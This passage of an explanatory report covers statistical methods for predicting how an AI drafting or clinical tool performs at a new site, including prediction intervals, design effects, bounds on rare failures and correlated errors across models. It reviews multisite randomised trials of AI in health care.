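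With a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean rate across councils is about 2.7%, which is above the median because a few councils have high rates. The mean also depends on whether evaluators give equal weight to each council or to each note. *Learning About and From Variation in Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials* (Raudenbush and Bloom, 2015) distinguishes an average over sites from an average over people. Suppose 20 small councils each write 1,000 notes a quarter, with failures in 1.5% of them, while four large councils each write 10,000, with failures in 4.5%. The average council has a failure rate of 2%, but 3.5% of all notes contain a failure. A council thinking of buying the tool may want the 2% figure, while a minister responsible for everyone described in the notes will probably want the 3.5% figure.

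Reports often describe variation between sites with I-squared, the share of the spread in site estimates that comes from true differences. It is a poor guide to how much sites differ, because it also depends on how many cases reviewers checked. With τ at 0.3, I-squared would be about 26% if each council supplied 200 notes and 78% if each supplied 2,000, even though the true differences between councils would be the same. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* (Hemming, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges this weakness and suggests reporting the between-site variance with a prediction interval.

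The formula above treats τ as known, but evaluators only have an estimate of it. Noma and Schwarzer found in simulations that intervals calculated this way contained the new site's true result much less often than the stated 95%, especially with five studies. Their method draws a plausible value of τ², then a plausible average given that value, then a result for a new site. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) describes a related method, whose intervals typically contain the true result 95% of the time when there are more than three studies.

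The next table shows how the number of councils affects the problem. It assumes that the estimate of τ is 0.3 and, generously, that reviewers know each tested council's rate exactly.

| Councils tested | 95% interval for τ | Range for a new council, from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 to 0.74 | 0.8% to 4.8% |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.51 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 24 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 1.1% to 3.7% |
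| 40 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 1.1% to 3.6% |

Testing more than 24 councils hardly narrows the range, because it doesn't make the councils more alike, but it does make the range more trustworthy. With six councils, a true standard deviation of 0.74 is still plausible, in which case the new council's rate could be close to 10%. Hemming and colleagues suggest more than about 40 sites for models of this kind, though they acknowledge that most trials have far fewer.

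### What recorded features explain

Some of the variation between councils goes with things that evaluators have recorded, such as the share of interviews held through an interpreter. Hoshino (2026), in *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization*, splits the total variance between sites, V, into a part that recorded features explain, B, and a part that remains among sites with the same features, R:

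V = B + R

Suppose the standard deviation between councils is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.64. If interpreter use accounts for 0.55 of that 0.64, the remaining variance is 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. For a new council with an average share of interpreted interviews, the predicted range for the failure rate could then narrow from 0.4%–9.7% to 1.1%–3.7%. In practice the narrower range would be a little wider than this, because evaluators also have to estimate how strongly interpreter use affects the failure rate.

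The share of variation between sites that recorded characteristics explain can differ by outcome. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections* measured how much GPs' prescribing varied between Australian practices, using the within-site correlation, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the share of the total variance that lies between sites. Adjusting for recorded characteristics cut the correlation from 0.08 to 0.02 for respiratory infections as a whole, so those characteristics accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation between practices. For bronchitis, they accounted for only about half, as the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

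A prediction interval for sites with given features still rests on a strong assumption. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, use four trials of two antidepressants to predict how the drugs would compare for particular kinds of patient in a new health system. Their method assumes that the trial settings and the new one all come from a single population. For the councils, this would mean treating the 25th as a random draw from the same pool as the other 24. If the first 24 volunteered and the 25th is buying the tool reluctantly, the spread among the volunteers may be a poor guide to its results.

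### Variation in effects

Effects can vary between sites even when their average is zero. Hemming and colleagues reanalysed a stepped-wedge trial in Guatemala, where 33 sites introduced a programme to encourage women to give birth in hospital. The average change was −0.02 hospital births per site per month, with a confidence interval of −1.81 to 1.77. The prediction interval for a new site ran from −8.15 to 8.11. They estimated that one site had lost about eight hospital births a month and another had gained nearly four.

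They also reanalysed a comparison of two drugs to prevent bleeding after childbirth, with 29,633 women at 23 centres. The average difference was again close to zero, but this time the prediction interval was narrow, from about 3% lower to 4% higher blood loss at a new centre. It was therefore reasonable to expect little difference between the drugs at a new centre, but not to assume that the programme would have no effect at a new site in Guatemala.

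The two trials could estimate this variation because each site supplied results both with and without the intervention. A parallel trial, where each site stays in one group throughout, can't do this without further assumptions. Hoshino proves this with two populations of sites that differ in this variation but whose results look identical in such a trial. The table restates the example using error rates.

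| Population | Share of councils | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Half | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| First | Half | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Second | Half | 1% | 3% | +2 |
| Second | Half | 3% | 1% | −2 |

In two hypothetical populations, half the councils have an error rate of 1% without the tool and half have 3%. In the first population, the tool changes nothing at any council. In the second, it raises the rate from 1% to 3% at half the councils and lowers it from 3% to 1% at the rest. A parallel trial would find the same result in both populations, with half the councils at 1% and half at 3% whether or not they had the tool. Reviewing a million notes per council would not help, because the trial never observes the same council both with and without the tool. Judging only from the spread of error rates in each arm, the standard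 deviation of the tool's effect could be anything from zero to two percentage points.

A parallel trial can still measure how the average effect changes with recorded features, which is the explained part, B. It can also show which of two fixed prediction rules is more accurate, but not how large either rule's errors are. Evaluators could therefore pick the better rule without knowing whether it predicts well.

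### Randomising within some sites

Hoshino's remedy is to randomise people within some sites, instead of assigning the whole site to one group. Each of these mixed sites then supplies an average with the intervention and an average without it. Evaluators choose the mixed sites at random, with known probabilities that can differ by type of site, so that the results represent the other sites. Having more mixed sites makes the estimate of the remaining variation more precise, but adding sites with only one group cannot make up for having too few mixed ones.

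Evaluators also need to remove sampling noise. When they square an estimated effect, its chance error can look like true variation. Hoshino avoids this by multiplying results from different people at the same site. These people's chance errors are independent, so they cancel on average.

The correction makes a large difference in data from Honduras, where an earlier trial randomly offered some poor households in each of 40 villages a package of productive assets, training and coaching. Hoshino analysed how much the effect on household consumption varied between villages, using village population and a measure of distance as the recorded features.

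| Variation in the effect between villages | Before correction | After correction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the two features | 0.00664 | 0.00463 | 0.00001 to 0.03318 |
| Remaining | 0.04081 | 0.00282 | 0 to 0.05784 |
| Share explained | 14% | 62% | not given |

The units are squared differences in the logarithm of consumption. The remaining variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20% of consumption before the correction and 5% after it. Most of the apparent difference between villages came from having only about 19 households per group in each village, so an analyst who skipped the correction would wrongly conclude that villages differed greatly for unknown reasons.

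However, the corrected figure's range includes both zero and the uncorrected estimate, so the data do not establish that the remaining variation is small. Hoshino's other example, a trial of aspirin after stroke, included 226 hospitals and about 16,000 patients. Even so, a deliberately cautious interval for the standard deviation of aspirin's effect on deaths within 14 days runs from zero to almost ten percentage points.

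Hoshino's method requires the intervention to be the same whether all or only some of a site takes part. This is plausible for a pill but less so for a drafting tool, because colleagues in one office influence one another. The method suits councils with several separate offices better, because evaluators could randomise the offices. They would need at least two offices per group in each council to separate true variation from noise this way, so only the larger councils would qualify.

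### What a stepped wedge adds

A stepped wedge trial measures every council both with and without the tool, so it can distinguish the two populations above. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) sets out a model that gives each site one random effect without the intervention and another with it. The model also estimates the correlation between the two effects, which a parallel trial cannot do. The correlation is positive in the first population, where councils with high error rates without the tool also have high rates with it, and negative in the second, where those councils have low rates with it.

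But a council's results with and without the tool come from different dates. Suppose error rates at most councils fall from 3% to 2% when the tool arrives, but one council's rate falls from 3% to 1%. The tool may work unusually well there, or a good team manager may have started in the same quarter. Subtracting the average change at councils still waiting for the tool removes only the changes that all councils share, so it would not remove the manager's effect.

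*Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis* (Thompson, Fielding and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this matters in a trial of deworming at 75 Kenyan schools. One group of schools started treatment in the first year, one in the second, and one not at all during the two years. The table shows the estimated odds of a child attending school with treatment relative to the odds without it.

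| Model | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same time trend and same effect at every school | 1.74 | 1.67 to 1.81 |
| Each school has its own time trend | 1.26 | 1.02 to 1.57 |
| Each school has its own effect | 1.25 | 0.96 to 1.62 |

The first model's interval is much too narrow. In simulations based on the trial, intervals like it contained the true effect less than a quarter of the time when either time trends or effects varied between schools. The other two models give similar averages but explain the variation differently, and fitting each one gave strong evidence for its own explanation.

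To choose between them, Thompson and colleagues first looked at the untreated schools and found that attendance clearly changed by different amounts from school to school. They then compared schools treated in both years with schools never treated, and found no sign that effects varied. The first test is convincing. By Hoshino's argument, the second is weaker than it looks, because no school in it was observed both with and without treatment. It could detect variation in effects only if that variation changed how much treated schools differed from one another.

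The Guatemalan result is open to the same doubt. That analysis assumed a common time trend, so some of the apparent variation in effects may be local changes over the 37 months. Starting reviews several quarters before the rollout and keeping some councils on a wait-list could reduce the problem, since both show how much error rates drift without the tool. Effects that change with length of use add a further complication.

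Even with no drift, the estimated effect for any one council would be very imprecise. A council in group B supplies 400 notes written without the tool and 600 written with it. If the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, as large as the fall itself. Halving the standard error would take four times as many notes.

This noise can also create a false link between a council's unaided error rate and the tool's effect there. A real link would appear if the tool helped careless councils and harmed careful ones, like the one at the end of the last section. Raudenbush and Bloom value such links because they indicate whether a programme narrows or widens inequality, but warn that existing methods do not estimate them reliably. One reason is that a council whose unaided sample contains extra errors by chance will seem to have a higher error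 rate, and to benefit more from the tool, than it really does. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of unaided notes to measure the starting rate and another to estimate the effect.

Variation in the failure rate is much easier to measure, because it needs no control group. Quarter 5 adds little to the estimate of the tool's effect, but it is especially useful here because it is the only quarter in which all 24 councils use the tool at once. An extra quarter of reviews after the rollout would double this evidence on how much failure rates differ.

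### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as a note that attributes abuse to the wrong person. If reviewers find none in the 4,800 notes from quarter 5, the true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If notes fail independently, the chance of finding no failures in n notes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 4,800 notes, the limit is 1 in 1,600.

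Notes from the same council do not fail independently, however, because they share staff, templates and types of case. The usual correction divides the number of notes by the design effect, which *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* applies to outbreaks of disease in clusters of people:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-site correlation

Here m is the number of notes per council. With 200 notes per council and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 2.99, so the 4,800 notes give about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The upper limit therefore roughly triples, to 1 in 535.

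When a failure is rare, even a correlation of 0.01 between notes from the same council can reflect a serious problem concentrated in a few councils. Suppose the failure occurs in 1% of notes at one council in twenty and never at the others. The average rate is 1 in 2,000, and the correlation is just under 0.01. A review of 200 notes at each of 24 councils would find no failures about 35% of the time, usually because the study included no affected council. If every council had the same average rate, the review would find none only 9% of the time.

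Evaluators who observe no failures cannot estimate the correlation from their own data. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) covers 10,249 treatments of young children's teeth. Staff reached parents after 8,548 of the treatments and found no harm that investigators attributed to the varnish. Most children had several treatments, so the paper gives three upper limits on the rate of harm: 0.035% if repeated treatments of a child were independent, 0.092% if their correlation was 0.5, and 0.148% if it was 1. Readers can choose the assumption they find credible.

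Evidence from primary care gives a rough idea of what correlation to assume for councils. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median correlation of 0.01 across 17 trials, and cites an earlier collection of 1,039 estimates with the same typical value. But the figure depends heavily on the outcome. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) calculated correlations for 112 measures at 73 practices in and around Vermont. Some illnesses had correlations below 0.001, while the correlation for whether a patient had recently had a kidney test was 0.288. Testing depends on what staff do, as does catching an error in a draft, so 0.01 may be too low for the councils. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 150.

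The limit also depends on how well the reviews detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the limit of 1 in 535 becomes about 1 in 270.

### More councils or more notes

The design effect also shows how to use a reviewing budget. The table gives the upper limit on a failure's rate when reviewers find no instances of it, assuming that the within-site correlation is 0.01 and reviewers make no mistakes.

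| Councils | Notes per council | Total notes | Equivalent independent notes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 800 | 4,800 | 534 | 1 in 178 |
| 24 | 200 | 4,800 | 1,605 | 1 in 535 |
| 24 | 400 | 9,600 | 1,924 | 1 in 641 |
| 48 | 200 | 9,600 | 3,211 | 1 in 1,070 |
| 96 | 50 | 4,800 | 3,221 | 1 in 1,074 |

Doubling the number of councils from 24 to 48 halves the limit, while checking twice as many notes at each of the original 24 barely lowers it. Spreading the original 4,800 notes over 96 councils gives as low a limit as checking 9,600 notes at 48. With only 24 councils, the limit cannot fall below 1 in 800, however many notes are checked.

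The rule of three applies to councils too. If reviewers checked every note at 24 councils and found no local problem, up to one council in eight could still have one. Checking 72 councils would reduce that to one in 24.

More notes per council are still worth having for some purposes. They help evaluators decide whether a particular council has a problem, and they help to estimate between-site variance when noise hides most of it. Recruiting another council, with its contracts, training and data agreements, may also cost far more than reviewing another 200 notes. Hoshino works out this trade-off for studies of how effects vary. If n people take part at each mixed site, the variance of one site's contribution to the estimated prediction error is:

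A + D/n + E / (n(n − 1))

Adding participants shrinks the last two terms but not A, which comes from true differences between sites. When each site has a fixed cost and each participant adds to it, there is usually a best number of participants per site, beyond which the money is better spent on another site. Evaluators can estimate A, D and E in a pilot. In the stroke trial, concentrating the mixed sites among small and medium-sized hospitals cut the variance by 34% compared with spreading them evenly.

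### One model at every council

All 24 councils use the same underlying language model, so adding councils samples more populations and working practices but not more models. In log-odds, the failure rate at council k with model version v is:

μ + m<sub>v</sub> + u<sub>k</sub>

The term u<sub>k</sub> represents what is unusual about the council, and m<sub>v</sub> what is unusual about the version. If every council uses the same version, m<sub>v</sub> is the same everywhere and cannot be estimated separately from μ. The between-site variance then excludes differences between versions, so the prediction interval applies only to a new council that uses the same version. Suppose that versions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and councils with one of 0.3. The prediction interval for the failure rate would then be roughly 0.6% to 6.4% for a new council on a new version, compared with 1.1%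 to 3.7% for a new council on the same version. The 0.5 is a guess, because variation between versions cannot be estimated from data on only one.

Extra copies of a model can add little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), pairs of AI agents running on the same model made strongly correlated errors on 50 forecasting questions, with an average correlation of 0.68. By the same reasoning as the design effect, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.5. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of questions right, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

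The councils' situation is slightly different because their copies of the model work on different cases, so twenty-four councils provide more evidence than one about how often the current version fails. A fault that affects every council equally is also easier to find than a local one, since notes from any council can reveal it and the within-site correlation is zero. But such a fault harms people at every council at once, and if an update introduces it after the study ends, the earlier reviews could not have revealed it.

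Using several suppliers may not solve this, because different companies' models often share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

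*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models share faults, because forecasters with no faults will still make identical errors if they all give an unpredictable event a 50% chance. None of this research tested note-drafting tools, so it doesn't measure how much a second supplier would help councils, but it suggests that two suppliers provide less than two independent chances of avoiding a fault.

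Councils can limit the damage by staging updates. If four councils receive each new version a few weeks before the rest, a new fault first reaches only those four instead of all 24. Reviewers would still have to check about 3,000 notes, or 750 from each of the four, for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one note in a thousand.

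## Randomised trials of AI across institutions

Researchers have randomised AI systems across hospitals, clinics and GP practices, in two cases on a much larger scale than 24 councils. The trials below all come from health care, so councils and police forces can learn more from their methods than from their results. A trial is more useful for predicting what will happen elsewhere if it also shows how much the effect differs between sites and counts the AI system's own errors.

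### Whole hospitals and practices

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial in China, found the clearest benefit to patients. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) compared 38 hospitals that received a support system for stroke care with 39 that provided usual care. The system analyses brain scans, classifies the cause of the stroke and recommends treatment. Among 21,603 patients, 2.9% at hospitals with the system had another stroke, a heart attack or a vascular death within three months, compared with 3.9% at the others. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events, was 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.93). An analysis at hospital level also found a reduction of about one percentage point, so the result doesn't depend on treating patients at the same hospital as independent.

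The size of the benefit is slightly puzzling. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of the recommended elements of care, against 89.8% at the others, which seems a small improvement to have prevented a quarter of vascular events. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly between the two groups. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' caution that differences in care patterns and outpatient treatment may have affected the findings. It also lists a technology company among the funders. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes 80 randomly assigned hospitals, three more than appear in the results.

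The trial tested the whole package, so a hospital thinking of copying it can't tell how much of the effect came from the scan analysis and how much from the treatment reminders. One physician who rated the paper for a McMaster University service expected the most benefit where staff follow guidelines poorly or care varies a lot. Several raters doubted that the result would apply in other settings.

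Each hospital was in only one arm, so the trial alone cannot show how much the effect varied between hospitals, for the reason Hoshino gives. The outcomes Zhang and colleagues list also don't include the AI system's errors, such as strokes whose cause it misclassified.

TRICORDER, a UK trial, covered more sites and found no benefit. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 GP practices and gave 96 of them stethoscopes that record 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Algorithms flag signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses at practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate at the others (0.86 to 1.02). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes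 in primary care examined* reports that detection of the other two conditions did not rise significantly either.

One reason is that GPs hardly used the device. The protocol left its use to their discretion, and they recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Kelshiker blamed the extra steps the device added and its poor integration with patient records.

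The researchers also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at the control practices. The rate of heart failure diagnosis was 2.33 times as high among the examined patients (1.28 to 4.26), and press reports in August 2025 relied on this analysis. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that this comparison is no longer randomised. GPs chose whom to examine, and the researchers could trace records for only about half of those patients. If GPs used the device when they already suspected heart trouble, diagnoses would be more common in that group even if the device did nothing.

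The two results can be partly reconciled because the examinations covered at most 1.8% of registered patients. If those patients would otherwise have accounted for 1.8% of new diagnoses, multiplying their rate by 2.33 would raise the total for all the practices by only 2.4%, far too little for this trial to detect. If they were at higher risk and would have accounted for 10% of diagnoses, the total would have risen by 13%, which the trial's interval rules out. The randomised result is therefore consistent with a useful device that few people used, but not with a large benefit among many high-risk patients.

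The 0.94 estimates what would happen at another practice if its GPs received the device and decided for themselves whether to use it. A practice that made the device part of every heart check would be introducing a different intervention. Evaluators also cannot simply adjust the result for the new practice's level of use, because nobody knows that level in advance.

TRICORDER does provide a measure of AI errors. According to Digital Health, two-thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. This figure doesn't show how many cases the device missed, and it combines all the practices. A reader of StatsChat found it strange to judge a diagnostic device by the number of diagnoses, and Lumley agreed that the main outcome should probably have been a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

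An earlier trial in primary care was more successful. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes how researchers randomised 120 teams, with 22,641 patients, either to use an algorithm that checked electrocardiograms for weak pumping of the heart or to work as usual. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the algorithm and 1.6% without it, an odds ratio of 1.32 (1.01 to 1.61). TRICORDER counted diagnoses among everyone registered at its practices, almost none of whom encountered the device, which may explain part of the difference between the two trials' results.

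### Clinicians within the same clinics

A trial in Kenya comes closest to measuring variation between sites. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult in 16 clinics belonging to one company, Penda Health. AI Consult is a language model that reads a clinician's entries in the patient's record and responds with advice and a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide most of the care, so every clinic had patients treated with and without the tool. This resembles the design Hoshino recommends for measuring how effects vary.

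The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinician didn't. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which points towards a benefit. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585.

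An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with difficult cases and from 1% to 0.75% at a clinic with easier ones. If 60% of patients with the tool attend the first clinic but only a third of those without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The tool appears slightly harmful although it prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics. Evaluators who randomise staff within sites need to compare outcomes with and without the tool at each site, or at least ensure the lottery balances the groups there.

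The tool improved what clinicians wrote. In 2,000 visits reviewed by experts, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34), and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36). In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the researchers suggests that patients' outcomes changed so little because many of them had conditions that clear up without much treatment. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

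Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, and that the effect varied between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.22 in log-odds. They call this variation low, but its interval is wide (0.01 to 0.67) because each clinic had only about 12 treatment failures. The pooled odds ratio in this analysis was 0.76 (0.50 to 1.12). From these figures, the usual prediction formula gives an odds ratio of about 0.40 to 1.45 for a new clinic. If 2% of treatments there fail without the tool, between 0.8% and 2.9% would fail with it.

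Even that range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 0.22 were exact. It also applies only to another clinic like Penda's, with the same records system, training and treatment protocols. A government health centre might be quite different, and the researchers want separate evidence from richer countries, where care is already better.

Experts also checked 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, and judged 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% unsafe. Because this check covered only red alerts, it didn't measure how often the tool gave a green signal while a clinician was making a serious mistake, which may be the more dangerous kind of error. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the red-alert cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, so the staff's use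 of the advice seems to have been a bigger problem than the advice.

The same company had hosted an earlier comparison covering 39,849 visits (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025), in which researchers randomised clinicians in blocks to have the tool or not (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2026). Agweyu and colleagues say it showed fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But a second study in the same network does not test whether that result holds elsewhere. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a non-randomised review of an older version, found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits checked and very different levels of use between clinics.

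Randomising staff within a clinic may have made the measured effect too small, because colleagues influence one another. A faulty setting also gave some of the control group access to the tool for a time, although the researchers recorded only 45 such violations.

### Two trials of AI scribes

The University of Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design that staggered the rollout across individuals rather than institutions. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 66 practitioners received an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week study. Burnout scores fell by 20%, but professional fulfilment showed only a trend towards improvement.

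The effect on working time is less certain than that summary suggests. Work outside normal hours fell by an average of 30 minutes, but Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* shows that leaving out the most extreme 3% of observations shrinks the reduction to about 11 minutes, with an interval that reaches zero. The 21-minute saving in time spent on notes changes less, falling to about 20 minutes without the most extreme 0.5%.

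The statistical model uses practitioners where the standard stepped wedge would use councils. The trial took place in only one institution, so the data can show how much practitioners differ but not how much institutions do. All 66 practitioners worked with the same records system and technical support. They had to own an Apple device and be willing to use the scribe. In 98% of the visits, the patient preferred English, so a hospital with many interpreted consultations would learn almost nothing from this trial about its own error rate.

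The schedule also limits what the trial can show about updates. Afshar and Baumann warn that the supplier can change the scribe without notice. The researchers found little sign that the effect on well-being changed over time, but everyone had access from week 13, so the second half of the study had no concurrent controls for measuring the effect of an update.

The Wisconsin team scored a random sample of 7,966 notes on several scales. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93, but these figures don't give a failure rate. If 28% of notes scored 3 and the rest scored 5, the average would be the same and the standard deviation nearly the same. Reviewers would still have to decide how many of the notes scoring 3 contained an error that mattered.

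*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) compared two AI scribes within the hospital system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or neither for two months.

| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in time per note, against no scribe | −9.5% | −1.7% |
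| 95% interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |

Only Nabla's result is statistically significant, but this does not establish that Nabla is better, because the trial compared each product with the control group and not with the other product. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between the products at about eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 15. This suggests that the products differ, and a result from one product may not apply to another even with the same staff and hospital.

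Doctors reported that both scribes "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies, with ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. A hospital cannot directly compare these ratings with its own failure rate.

Each trial took place in one institution, so combining them doesn't isolate the institution's effect. Wisconsin used a third product, made by Abridge, and its practitioners used it for a median of 71% of notes. If the time savings differ, the cause could be the product, how much staff used it, the kind of practitioner who volunteered, or the hospital system, and two trials are too few to separate these explanations. Measuring how much of the difference came from the hospital system would require several hospitals to test the same two products with the same rules for taking part.

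### Staggering hospitals and cities

In 2021, four hospitals in Houston began a stepped-wedge trial with whole hospitals as the units. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which tested software that checks brain scans for a blocked artery and sends alerts to the stroke team's phones. Among 243 patients who had the clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.2).

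The main analysis left out calendar time, which the standard stepped-wedge model includes. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues added a time trend, the estimate barely changed, at 11.3 minutes, but its interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. The order of the hospitals was also not fully random, because the team put the large academic hospital last to give it time to prepare. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which the researchers couldn't readily explain. An 11-minute saving is unlikely to explain that drop by itself, so the patients before and after the switch may have differed in other ways.

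The paper reports one effect for all four hospitals, which share a health system, a records system and some of their doctors. It cannot give the software's failure rate because it includes only people who had a clot removed. The data would leave out patients whose blocked artery both the software and the staff missed, as well as people for whom the software raised a false alarm.

#### Four Korean hospitals

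The VITAL-MD trial used a similar design with far more patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. The system, DeepCARS, uses four routine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. Four hospitals switched from their usual warning scores to DeepCARS in random order over the year to March 2026. The team expected about 72,700 patients and plans to submit results in 2027.

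Earlier evidence on such systems is mixed. Of two US trials described by Kim and colleagues, CoMET found no improvement in patient outcomes, while CONCERN found a significant fall in deaths. Both took place largely where researchers had developed the systems, so neither shows how a system performs at an unfamiliar hospital, which VITAL-MD is meant to test.

The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients whose risk score crosses the alert threshold at least once. The team assumed the system would reduce the rate from 6.7% to 4.0%. Each hospital has its own threshold, chosen so that the number of alerts roughly matches the number its emergency team already handles. This is sensible for the staff, but the four hospitals therefore run different configurations. A hospital with a small emergency team may need a high threshold, and would then miss more patients. The patients who count towards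 the main outcome also differ, because a score that triggers an alert at one hospital might not do so at another.

The design would allow a good count of failures because the system calculates scores before each hospital's start date but hides them from clinicians. Nobody can act on an alert while the scores are hidden, so the share of cardiac arrests that happen without one is a fair measure of how often the system misses them. After the start date the measure is harder to interpret, because successful alerts prevent some of the arrests that would have counted as correct predictions. At the planned numbers, each hospital would have about 23 cardiac arrests among flagged patients in each 2.4-month phase. That should give a rough estimate of the miss rate at the last hospital to switch, which has four phases of hidden scores, but a very imprecise estimate at the first, which has only one phase.

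#### What four sites can show

Four hospitals can provide decent evidence about the average effect at those four, especially when each contributes thousands of patients. However, four hospitals can switch in only 24 possible orders. A test that relies only on the random ordering compares the actual result with what each of the other orders would have produced, so its p-value cannot be below 1 in 24, or about 4%. In Houston, one hospital's place was fixed, which left six possible orders and a minimum of 17%. Both trials used statistical models that can give smaller p-values, but only by making assumptions about how outcomes vary between hospitals and over time.

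A study of only four sites provides much less information about how a system would perform at another site than a larger study does. The table extends the last section's calculation for councils, in which the median council has a failure rate of 2%, to smaller studies.

| Sites tested | 95% interval for the between-site standard deviation | Range for a new site, from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
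| 4 | 0.17 to 1.12 | 0.5% to 8.0% |
| 9 | 0.20 to 0.57 | 1.0% to 4.1% |
| 24 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 1.1% to 3.7% |

With four sites, the failure rate at a new council could be anywhere from one in 200 notes to one in 12. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the variation between hospitals will be imprecise. They had planned to include more hospitals, but two of the six they assessed dropped out after losing their emergency teams to budget pressures.

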